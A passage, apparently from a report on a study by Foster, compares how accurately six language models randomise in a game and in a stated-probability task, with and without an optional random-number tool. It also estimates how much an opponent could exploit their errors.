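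In Foster's game, calling the random-number tool was optional for the models. The table compares their use of it at the higher prizes with their average errors. An error is the distance, in percentage points, from the stated probabilities in the first task and from equilibrium in the game.

| | Stated probabilities, no tool | Stated probabilities, with tool | Tool use in the game at higher prizes | Game, with tool |
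|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 16.8 | 2.1 | nearly always | 2.2 |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | 4.8 |
| **Nemotron 3.5 Lightning** | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | 5.4 |
| **Qwen3.8** | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | 8.5 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (largest prize) | 12.0 |
| **Gemma 4** | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | 19.1 |

Gemma was the most accurate of the six when Foster stated the probabilities, and the least accurate in the game. It used the tool in 98 per cent of its decisions when the prize was small. When the prize was larger, it used the tool in only 7 per cent of them and mostly chose the option with the prize. Gemini and Qwen also used the tool less as the prize rose. Nemotron nearly always drew a number but chose the wrong probabilities as Column.

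Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain from these errors after seeing half of a model's replies and playing against the other half. Even when the models had the tool, the opponent could earn about 4 to 14 per cent more than the equilibrium payoff against Gemma, Gemini, Qwen and Nemotron. Foster found no clear gain against Haiku and Luna. Foster recommends that users who already know the right probabilities state them and supply the tool, instead of leaving the model to decide whether to randomise.
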